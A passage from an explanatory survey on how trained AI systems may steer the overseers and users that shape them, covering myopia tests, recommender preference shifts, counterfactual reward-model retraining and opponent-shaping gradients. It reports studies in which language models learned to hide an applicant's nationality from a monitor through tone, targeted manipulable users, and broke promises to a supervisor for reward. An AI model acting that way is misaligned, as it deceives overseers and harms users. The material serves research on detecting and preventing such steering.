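The paper works through the start of an example with five agents, all cooperating and all earning 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 because its predecessor in that environment had cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2 because it had already defected in its own. The outer loop then overwrites the original defector with a copy of the new one. On the step after that, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to replace defectors with cooperators.

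Q-learning has no outer loop, so it isolates the correlation. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but acts at random 10% of the time, so it takes the other action on about 5% of steps. If an agent has spent half its time mostly cooperating and half mostly defecting, nearly all its experience of each action comes from the period when it mostly took that action. Rewards were higher in the cooperative period, so, ignoring the moments of switching, its average reward is about −0.1 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting. Defection looks worse, although it would have earned 1/2 more than cooperation on every step. REINFORCE avoids this mistake because it does not pool rewards collected under different past policies.

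In three of the five runs shown in the paper's main text, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Of all 30 runs, 10 ended in majority cooperation, and the pattern persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The estimates for the two actions stayed close together in these runs, at around −0.07. A plausible reason is that an occasional defection gets a reward of 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting, but repeated defection lowers the agent's rewards and brings that estimate back down.

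To get this result, the researchers started each agent as if it had just cooperated and gave it one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2. Without this preparation, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment proves that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives no reason to think the failure is common.

Correlation can also spread a behaviour under policy-gradient training, through a different mechanism. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy policy trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm used on language models. Reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A phrase that happens to occur in better answers could spread in the same way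 and change a reward model, even with no incentive to change it.

A planted-incentive test therefore needs a control. Krueger and colleagues also ran versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating either left the immediate reward unchanged or raised it, to help separate a real bias toward the future from chance and poor optimisation. For the phrase that makes the next reward model more lenient, the natural control would be a phrase that lowers the immediate reward by the same amount but has no effect on retraining.

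### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article to see whether the results held in a setting closer to an application. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing the top article always increases that user type's interest in its topic. How often users of that type return depends on how much the article interested them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

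Each trial had 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the same initial population of users. Every ten steps, the outer loop, population-based training, replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. The researchers ran 20 trials and matched each with a run that had the same random seeds but no outer loop. The matched runs were needed because users in this simulation change no matter what the recommender does, so the experiment could measure only how much the outer loop added to that change.

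With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further than with ordinary training. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. At equal accuracy, population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can detect the incentive.

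That threshold is open to some doubt. Accuracy partly results from the shift, because a narrower audience is easier to predict, so a recommender above 60% may already have lost many of its hard-to-predict users. The results also depended on the simulation's settings. They held when users started out roughly evenly spread across types, and when the mix of users changed faster than any one type's interests. But if the threshold is real, tests on small models could be misleading, since a weak learner could pass where a stronger one trained by the same algorithm would fail.

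### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which keeps the outer loop but removes the advantage it gives to investment. The method trains several learners, each in a separate copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner to arrive, which is one of its rivals in selection.

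In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain training, and none of the Q-learning agents settled into cooperating most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift caused by population-based training, and it made learning harder for recommenders trained without an outer loop. The researchers' explanation is that each copy of the environment develops its own audience, so what a recommender learned in one copy may be wrong for the next. The unit tests do not have this problem, because the best myopic behaviour is the same in every copy.

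Iterated RLHF looks more like the news simulation. Context swapping would require several reward models, each learning from a different sequence of answers, and they would probably diverge as the audiences did. Developers could keep the reward models similar by pooling all the comparisons, but each policy would then be trained partly on a reward model that its own answers had influenced.

### From toy learners to language models

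Failing a unit test proves that an algorithm can reveal the incentive. How much a pass shows depends on why the algorithm passed. The derivation for REINFORCE does not depend on the size of the policy, so it gives some reason to expect that larger models trained by similar methods will also get no credit for improving their later situation. However, like a causal diagram, the derivation covers only what training rewards. In Carlsmith's example, an agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. A language model might be able to represent such a goal, though a policy that consists of one number cannot.

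The other worry is the outer loop, in which language-model developers adjust settings, compare runs and keep the best. *Non-myopia stories* argues that this is a weak form of the same selection, and Carlsmith also expects it to be weak relative to gradient descent. Choosing the best of 16 runs provides at most four bits of selection, whereas population-based training selects again after every interval. Nobody seems to have measured whether a few bits are enough. In iterated RLHF, the danger would be greatest if developers ranked runs by the scores from each run's own reward model, because a run that had made its reward model lenient would then have an advantage. Scoring every run with one separate evaluator would remove that advantage.

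The closest experiments on language models are Farquhar and colleagues' tests of MONA, their myopic training method. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A frozen monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model could therefore gain by hiding the nationality in the rewritten text, which was its own next input.

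Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the rewriting with the reward for the later decision, and it taught the model to signal an applicant's nationality through tone. The model's summary for an English applicant described the same finances more negatively than its summary for a Welsh one. The model almost never triggered the monitor, and it scored higher than any model could without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA showed no such dependence in any of five runs.

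Ordinary reinforcement learning is supposed to count later rewards within a task, so its result is less surprising than Q-learning's. MONA's pass is more informative because it shows myopic training hiding a planted incentive from a language model. In the separate task where the model wrote its own tests, Farquhar and colleagues found that the model trained with MONA had tried the exploit during training, so it did not pass simply because it never came across the opportunity. None of these experiments included an outer loop or an overseer that learned.

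Language models can also learn to exploit rare incentives during training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports experiments that trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A test of average behaviour alone could easily miss this. The reward came from the manipulated users' own feedback, though, so the result does not show whether a model would give up reward now to influence a later overseer.

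No one appears to have published a run of the prisoner's dilemma test on a language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, a post by one of the test's designers, explains why running one would be awkward. The test evaluates learning algorithms, and a pretrained model must first be given a goal. If the goal comes from a prompt, the result may depend on the wording. The author prefers to fine-tune the model inside the test with myopic reinforcement learning, and would treat persistent cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. But a language model might also cooperate because it is imitating forward-looking people in its training text, or defect because it recognises the test from that text.

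Fine-tuning also makes the test harder, because it penalises the behaviour the test looks for. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers a model that wants reward in future training episodes and tries to change an evaluator to get it. The attempt wastes effort in the current episode and may be penalised, so training will tend either to remove the motive or to teach the model to conceal it until training ends. A model that defects after fine-tuning could be in either condition.

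An alternative is to plant a belief in a trained model without changing its training environment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when trained to believe that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

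The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested, and they show examples of models doing so. Comparing checkpoints also links the result to the training process, since sensitivity to the grader grew as reinforcement learning continued. But the models could only obey or disregard the grader, not change it.

A model may care about its current grader but not about later ones. *RL creates split personas* quotes an August 2026 risk report in which the AI company Anthropic describes training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. Anthropic found that the term "reward-on-the-episode seeker" described the resulting model reasonably well. If that description is accurate, the model would exploit its current overseer but would have no reason to give up reward to get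 a more lenient overseer later.

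## The view that steering is a difference from what the overseer would otherwise have become

A planted incentive shows how a learning algorithm behaves in a small environment, but developers usually want to know whether a particular model has changed a particular overseer, and by how much. The direct approach is to estimate what that overseer would have become without the model, then measure how far the actual overseer differs from that estimate. This requires no assumptions about the model's objective or motives.

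A shifted overseer can also do damage when nothing rewarded the shift, as happened with the keyword "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. Similarly, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that myopic recommenders, which have been proposed as a way to prevent manipulation, can still influence users in systematically undesirable ways. In their simulation, a myopic recommender pushed users' preferences in the same direction as a foresighted one, though less far.

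### Retraining the overseer on other answers

When the overseer is a reward model, developers can estimate the baseline by experiment. *Counterfactual retraining* means training the overseer again on altered data and comparing the results. For a policy and its reward model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Give the policy under test and a reference policy the same prompts, and collect the same number of answer pairs from each.
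2. Have the same raters compare the answers in both sets.
3. Train a reward model on each set with identical settings, and repeat this over several random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.
4. Score all the reward models on a fixed list of probe questions, each with two prepared answers that neither policy wrote.
5. Compare the gap between the two groups of reward models with the spread inside each group.

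The last step is necessary because reward models trained on the same data can still differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance in the score of a preferred answer ranged from 3.81 for chat questions to 5.14 for safety questions, or a standard deviation of about two points. If a developer trained one reward model on each policy's answers and found a two-point difference, that would be little evidence that the policies caused it.

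Some of that spread is harmless. A reward model can add a constant to its scores for every answer to a prompt without changing which answer scores higher, so a probe should record the difference in score between two prepared answers. The ten reward models agreed more closely on this difference than on the raw scores, but how much more closely depended on the subject. The median variance of the difference was 1.38 for chat questions and 0.01 for reasoning questions.

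These figures give an idea of how many seeds a test would need. With $K$ reward models in each group and a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds, the gap between the group averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/K}$$

which is roughly how far chance alone would move it. For five models per group, that comes to 0.74 points on a typical chat pair and 0.06 on a typical reasoning pair. A real shift of half a point would be obvious on the reasoning pair and invisible on the chat pair, where detecting it at two standard errors would take about 44 reward models in each group. Averaging over many similar pairs brings the number down, provided that a seed's errors on one pair are not repeated on the others.

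The choice of probes also matters. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data and found that they disagreed on other data. Their disagreement tended to grow as a policy was trained against one of them. Developers most want to know how the overseer will judge the unfamiliar answers that the next policy will write, but models trained from different seeds differ most on those answers.

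The outputs of reward models that started from different pretraining runs differed more than those of reward models that shared one. Varying only the later stages of training is enough to test whether a policy shifted reward models built on a particular pretrained network. A claim about reward models in general would require several pretrained networks, which would take much more compute.

If the overseer is a language model acting as a judge, the spread depends on how developers train it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) retrained three language models along five different training paths with three seeds each, then measured their agreement with Democratic Party positions. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may add to the spread because a new seed also changes the answers the model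 writes during training and the rewards it receives. Developers therefore need to measure the spread for their own overseer instead of using a figure from another.

### An illustration with ten reward models

Suppose developers suspect that a policy's habit of complimenting users on their questions has made its reward model fond of compliments. They write 100 probe pairs that differ only in whether the answer opens with a compliment. They then train five reward models on the policy's answers and five on answers from the model it started as. For each reward model, they record the average lead of the complimentary version. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

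| Reward models trained on answers from | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy under test | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reference policy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The gap is 0.7. The variances within the two groups are 0.060 and 0.065, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.060}{5} + \frac{0.065}{5}} \approx 0.16$$

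The gap is more than four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to the seeds. A single comparison would have been unreliable, because the gap is 0.1 between the third test model and the second reference model, and 1.3 between the second test model and the fifth reference model.

The reference group also scores compliments higher, by 0.3 points. The tested policy did not cause that part of the preference, which may reflect what raters like. Developers who looked only at the current reward model would have attributed the whole 1.0-point lead to the policy.

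The standard error has to come from the ten training runs, because the 100 probes are not 100 independent observations. The probes only make the average for each reward model more precise.

### What the reference decides, and what it costs

A different reference policy would change the gap's size and meaning. If the reference is the model from which training began, the gap reflects everything that training changed about the policy's answers, including real improvements that may have taught the reward model to recognise better work. If the reference is the policy from the previous round, the gap reflects only the latest change and can miss a slow drift. A shift of 0.1 points per round might never stand out from the noise, but it would add up to a full point after ten rounds.

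Developers who suspect a specific behavior, such as giving compliments, can make a narrower comparison. They could take the tested policy's own answers, delete the compliments, and have raters compare the edited versions. The two datasets would then match in almost everything except the compliments, so developers could attribute a gap between the reward models trained on them to the compliments. However, this method finds only what developers already suspect. A comparison with the starting model might reveal an unexpected change, but only if some of the probes cover it.

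Even a single round takes a lot of computation and labeling. The example above needed ten reward models, while ordinary training needs one, and each is typically trained on hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. Raters must also label a set of reference answers that has no other use.

A complete baseline for iterated RLHF requires even more training. Without the tested policy, the first reward model would have been different, so the next policy would have trained on different scores and written different answers. Comparing the histories with and without the tested policy over four rounds, with five seeds for each, requires training 40 reward models and 40 policies. Retraining in only one round measures just one step of this process. The amount of training required explains the interest in influence functions, which try to estimate the result of retraining from a single trained model.

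### How much change is possible

Counterfactual retraining measures the change that a particular policy caused. For some purposes it is more useful to know how much change a policy could cause. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this for digital platforms, partly to help antitrust authorities in markets whose boundaries and prices are hard to define. A platform's *performative power* is the largest average change that its available actions can cause in a population:

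$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{f}\big)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the population and $F$ is the set of actions the platform could take. For each person $i$, $z_i$ is that person's current data, and $z_i^f$ is what the data would be if the platform took action $f$. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and the supremum selects the action with the largest effect.

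For a video site, $z_i$ might be the number of minutes a day that someone spends on one genre. If a new ranking algorithm makes half the viewers watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, average viewing stays the same. The formula still gives a change of ten minutes, because it averages the size of each person's change, regardless of direction. It takes a supremum over actions, so the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on $P$. An investigator can establish that bound without knowing what the platform is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds.

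The definition also applies to an overseer if we replace the $n$ people with $n$ probe pairs. Then $z_i$ is the overseer's present verdict on pair $i$, $F$ contains the sets of answers that the policy could supply for the next round of training, and $P$ is the largest average change in verdicts that any of those sets could produce. Retraining the overseer on any one set gives a lower bound on $P$, and developers could look for a higher one by training policies to shift the overseer on purpose.

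Random seeds inflate the measured distances, because distances can't be negative and so chance differences don't cancel out. If the verdicts of reward models trained on identical data are normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, two such models will differ by about $1.13s$ on average. On a typical chat pair in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, that is 1.3 points of apparent power when only the seed has changed. Averaging each verdict over many seeds before calculating distances removes most of this error.

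A platform with little performative power also has little to gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues distinguish two ways a platform can make its predictions more accurate: learning to predict people as they are, and steering them toward behaviour that is easier to predict. They prove that a platform that only learns does worse than the best possible strategy by at most $4L_zP$, where $P$ is its performative power and $L_z$ is the rate at which prediction error can change as people's data change.

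A similar argument works for a policy. Suppose nothing the policy writes can change the overseer's score for any answer by more than $\varepsilon$. Planning its effect on the overseer can then raise the score of the answers it chooses by at most $\varepsilon$, and failing to plan can lower the score by at most another $\varepsilon$, so a foresighted policy gains at most $2\varepsilon$ over one that treats the overseer as fixed. This bound requires a limit on how much every score that could matter can change, whereas $P$ is an average over probes. An overseer might be stable on most questions but easily moved on a few, and a policy could concentrate on those.

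High power proves much less, since a policy may be able to move its overseer only in directions that don't raise the policy's reward, or may never use the ability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the measure can be used either to assess what a platform could do or to quantify what it has done. Only the second use gives evidence of steering.

Competition reduces each platform's power. In one model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, each person chooses at random among $C$ platforms, so a change by one platform reaches only a fraction $1/C$ of the population. If all the platforms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly. Similarly, a single policy may struggle to shift an overseer that learns from many different policies. That protection would disappear if the policies were copies of one model or had learned the same habits from similar training.

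To estimate a platform's power from existing studies of how an item's position affects clicks, Hardt and colleagues assume that what one viewer sees does not affect what another viewer does. The equivalent assumption fails for reward models. The comparisons in a preference dataset affect one another, because each changes parameters that the reward model uses to score every answer. Developers therefore can't safely measure the effect of a few comparisons and scale up the result, and a reliable figure requires retraining on the whole set.

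### Simulating people who cannot be reset

Counterfactual retraining is impossible with people, but recommender platforms keep logs of what each user saw and chose. Carroll and colleagues use such logs to learn how preferences change, then simulate how they would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.

Their model represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item of content as a vector $x_t$. The user's engagement with the item is $u_t^\top x_t$, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The method assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. From a selection $s_t$, the user picks item $x$ with probability

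$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u_t}$$

where $P(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the selection and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks the most engaging items. For two items with equal shares, this is the Bradley-Terry model again, with $\beta\, x^\top u_t$ as the score.

The researchers train a neural network to predict each user's next choice from that user's history. The network must first estimate the user's current preferences and then apply the choice rule, so it can predict well only by learning how preferences develop. To simulate a new recommender, they have it choose a selection, sample the user's choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history, and repeat. A second network estimates a user's initial preferences from later choices. The researchers cannot reset a real person, but with that estimate they can simulate how the same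 user would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning.

The simulated preferences still need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues define *safe shifts*, which are changes in preference that they trust not to be particularly harmful, and flag recommenders that lead users far from them. The distance is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

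The first term is the user's engagement with the items chosen under the recommender $\pi$. The second is the engagement the same items would have produced if the user's preferences had followed the safe path. A large $D$ means users enjoy what they choose mainly because the recommender has changed their preferences.

The paper uses two safe paths. In one, preferences never change. In the other, they follow *natural shifts*, the drift that would occur under a recommender that shows random content. Ideally, the researchers would know how preferences would develop if people could see and process all the available content themselves. The researchers use random content as a rough approximation because it at least removes the recommender's own agency.

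### A recommender with a penalty for shifting its users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. Preferences were directions on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. They made users choose more consistently around 80 degrees and especially around 270, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users toward those regions. Under random content, users drifted toward one of the regions, while a foresighted recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove them to the other.

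The researchers then trained recommenders to maximise a total of three equally weighted terms: actual engagement, the value of the chosen items under users' initial preferences, and their value under natural shifts. The last two terms act as a penalty for moving users away from the safe paths. With full access to the simulated users, the results were:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural shifts | Total |
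|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Foresighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Foresighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the foresighted recommender had the highest engagement and the lowest total. Its users were choosing things they would have found worthless by their initial preferences. The penalty reduced its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised its total from 6.33 to 16.05. The distance from natural shifts, which is the first column of figures minus the third, fell from 8.58 to 0.71.

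The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the total, so the rise in the total shows that the penalty works as an objective, but not whether users were better off. The paper describes the 30% loss of engagement as slight, but a commercial platform would probably disagree.

A real platform would have to use the learned model of its users, since it cannot observe their preferences. When the researchers trained and evaluated recommenders with the learned model, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the model overestimated the total for the unpenalised recommender, which had shifted its users most, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was much closer, at 15.15 compared with a true figure of 15.52. The overestimate may have occurred because the unpenalised recommender took users into situations that were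 rare in the logs.

The logs were also favourable to the method. Half came from a recommender that showed the full range of content 80% of the time, so the network's data included conditions much like the random baseline. Logs from a real platform may be less informative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if a system always made the same prediction for the same kind of person, its logs may not show whether the person or the prediction caused the outcome. Some randomness in past predictions helps to separate the two.

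The assumed choice rule may be the weakest part of the method. Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring preferences from choices is too hard without such an assumption. Their estimates stayed good when they made the rule moderately wrong but worsened when they made it more wrong. The network's errors in predicting choices, which a real platform could observe, gave some warning of this. But different preferences can sometimes lead to identical choices, and then no amount of choice data can distinguish them.

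In the Bradley-Terry model, a human rater who develops stronger preferences produces the same data as one who starts paying closer attention, since both choose the higher-scoring answer more consistently. A platform that assumed a fixed level of attention would mistake closer attention for stronger preferences and wrongly conclude that the rater had been influenced.

### One case, three verdicts

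A more fundamental objection is that no baseline is neutral. If a rater changes her mind about a theorem after reading the model's clear proof, comparing her with the rater she would have been without the model counts the proof as influence, alongside flattery and repetition. Random content also shapes the people who see it, so it is not a neutral baseline either. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They also do not want a system that tries to keep people's preferences from changing.

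Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine the objection formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person might be in, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can move the person from one to another. A policy *influences* the person if it gives the sequence of cognitive states a different probability distribution than a policy of doing nothing would.

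Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. With his original views, Bob values doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. As a believer, he values doing nothing at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100. Over three steps, starting from his original views, the totals are:

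| Preferences used to judge | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| His current preferences at each step | 30 | 100 |
| His final preferences | 30 | 300 |

Bob's initial preferences favour leaving him alone. His current preferences favour converting him, because the loss of 100 on the first step is followed by two gains of 100. Over only two steps, conversion would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20, so this result depends on how far ahead the system looks. His final preferences favour conversion even over a single step, because they are the preferences he has after the system has converted him.

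The paper gives a second example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the unconverted Bob and the energised Diana. No formula based only on the structure of the problem can give both answers, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

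Judging by natural shifts protects Bob, whose views would not have changed by themselves, but it fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. An assistant that pushes him into poetry therefore satisfies his natural preferences, even though he would come to hate being a poet and end up very different from the person he would otherwise have become.

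Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious is a test that they propose themselves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

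Here $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ as judged from state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. A good proof could pass the test if the rater would be glad of it both before and after reading it. In Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing passes, so the test rules out the nudge as well as the conversion.

According to the same paper, standard RLHF most resembles judging by final preferences, because raters compare answers after reading them, when an answer may already have persuaded them. Regular retraining does not necessarily correct this, since Bob, once persuaded, would ask for more of the same in the next round of data collection.

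### Where an outside standard exists

The objection is much weaker against measurements on reward models. A reward model is supposed to predict what raters prefer, so developers can check it against the raters without deciding how it ought to have developed. In the keyword experiment, the reward model favored "AI" against the rater's own preference, which is an error under any baseline. Counterfactual retraining is then needed only to measure how much of such an error came from the policy's answers.

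Some influence on human raters can be checked in the same way. If a model convinces raters that a false medical claim is true, their belief can be compared with the facts. Tastes and values have no such standard, so choosing a baseline for them is partly a moral judgement about which changes in a person are legitimate. Developers can at least state which baseline they used and report results for more than one. In the recommender simulation, users' preferences under the unpenalised foresighted system were far from both their initial preferences and their natural shifts, so either baseline showed that the system had moved them. If the two baselines had given different results, more data would not have settled which one to use.

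## The view that steering is a term in the model's gradient

Counterfactual retraining takes a lot of compute, and a large shift in the overseer may not have raised the policy's own scores. If the overseer learns by gradient descent, developers may be able to measure the effect and the incentive together. The overseer's next parameters are then a function of the policy's current ones, so developers can differentiate the policy's expected reward through the overseer's update. One term of the resulting gradient measures the change in reward from the current overseer, and the other measures what the policy gains or loses by changing the overseer.

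### Differentiating through another learner's step

The method comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once and each usually treats the others as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an alternative, LOLA for short. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and expected returns $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. An ordinary learner raises $V_1$ while holding $\theta_2$ at its current value. A LOLA agent maximises the return it will get after the other agent has taken one more learning step:

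$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here $\eta$ is agent 2's step size, and the formula for $\Delta\theta_2$ assumes that agent 2 is itself an ordinary learner. For a small step,

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

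Both factors in the last product can depend on $\theta_1$, so differentiating it gives two extra terms. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, write out the whole gradient. For two agents that maximise their returns, it is

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1}_{\text{ordinary}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)\,\Delta\theta_2}_{\text{anticipation}} + \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1}_{\text{shaping}}$$

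The anticipation term adjusts agent 1 to the parameters agent 2 is about to have. The shaping term arises because agent 2's step depends on $\theta_1$, and only this term accounts for agent 1's influence on what agent 2 learns. Foerster and colleagues drop the anticipation term to concentrate on shaping. Letcher and colleagues also study LookAhead, a learner that keeps the anticipation term and drops the shaping term, so it prepares for the other agent's predicted step but ignores its own influence on that step.

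The shaping term multiplies the effect of $\theta_1$ on agent 2's learning step by the effect of agent 2's parameters on agent 1's return. A causal diagram would show these two effects as links in a path from the decision, through the other learner, to the reward. If either link is missing, the term is zero. Otherwise, its size can be used to compare the strength of two incentives, which a diagram does not show.

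A small game shows the trade that this term creates. Let

$$V_1 = \theta_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2, \qquad V_2 = \theta_1\theta_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2^2$$

Agent 1 benefits when $\theta_2$ is high and pays a cost for moving its own parameter away from zero. Agent 2 does best by matching $\theta_1$. Start with $\theta_2 = 0$ and a step size of 0.5. An ordinary learner in agent 1's place sees a return of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2$ and stays at $\theta_1 = 0$. A LOLA agent takes into account that agent 2 will step to $0.5\,\theta_1$, so it maximises

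$$0.5\,\theta_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2$$

and chooses $\theta_1 = 0.5$. This costs it 0.125 now. Agent 2 then moves to $\theta_2 = 0.25$, which is worth 0.25 to agent 1, for a net gain of 0.125.

A LookAhead learner would stay at zero, because the two parameters do not interact in $V_1$ and the anticipation term, which accounts for agent 2's predicted step, vanishes. The shaping term is 0.5 everywhere and the ordinary gradient is $-\theta_1$, so the two cancel at $\theta_1 = 0.5$. Agent 1 stays there, although ordinary learning would pull it back toward zero.

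Letcher and colleagues object that this calculation can assume a response that hasn't happened. When two agents update at the same moment, agent 2 can't react to the new $\theta_1$ until its next step. The objection is much weaker in iterated RLHF, because the policy updates first and then writes the answers used to retrain the reward model. Developers also have the reward model's parameters and loss function, whereas an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent may have to infer both from the opponent's behaviour.

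### How far one example moves a trained model

A reward model takes thousands of steps between rounds, so a formula for a single step is not enough. What matters is how its final parameters depend on the data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a tool for this from statistics into deep learning. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\phi$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and minimise again:

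$$\hat\phi_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\phi\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i; \phi) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z; \phi)$$

The *influence function* is the rate at which the solution moves as the extra weight grows from zero:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{d\hat\phi_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell(z; \hat\phi)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\phi \ell$ measures how the example's loss changes with the parameters. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the influence large in directions where moving the parameters barely raises the loss on the other examples.

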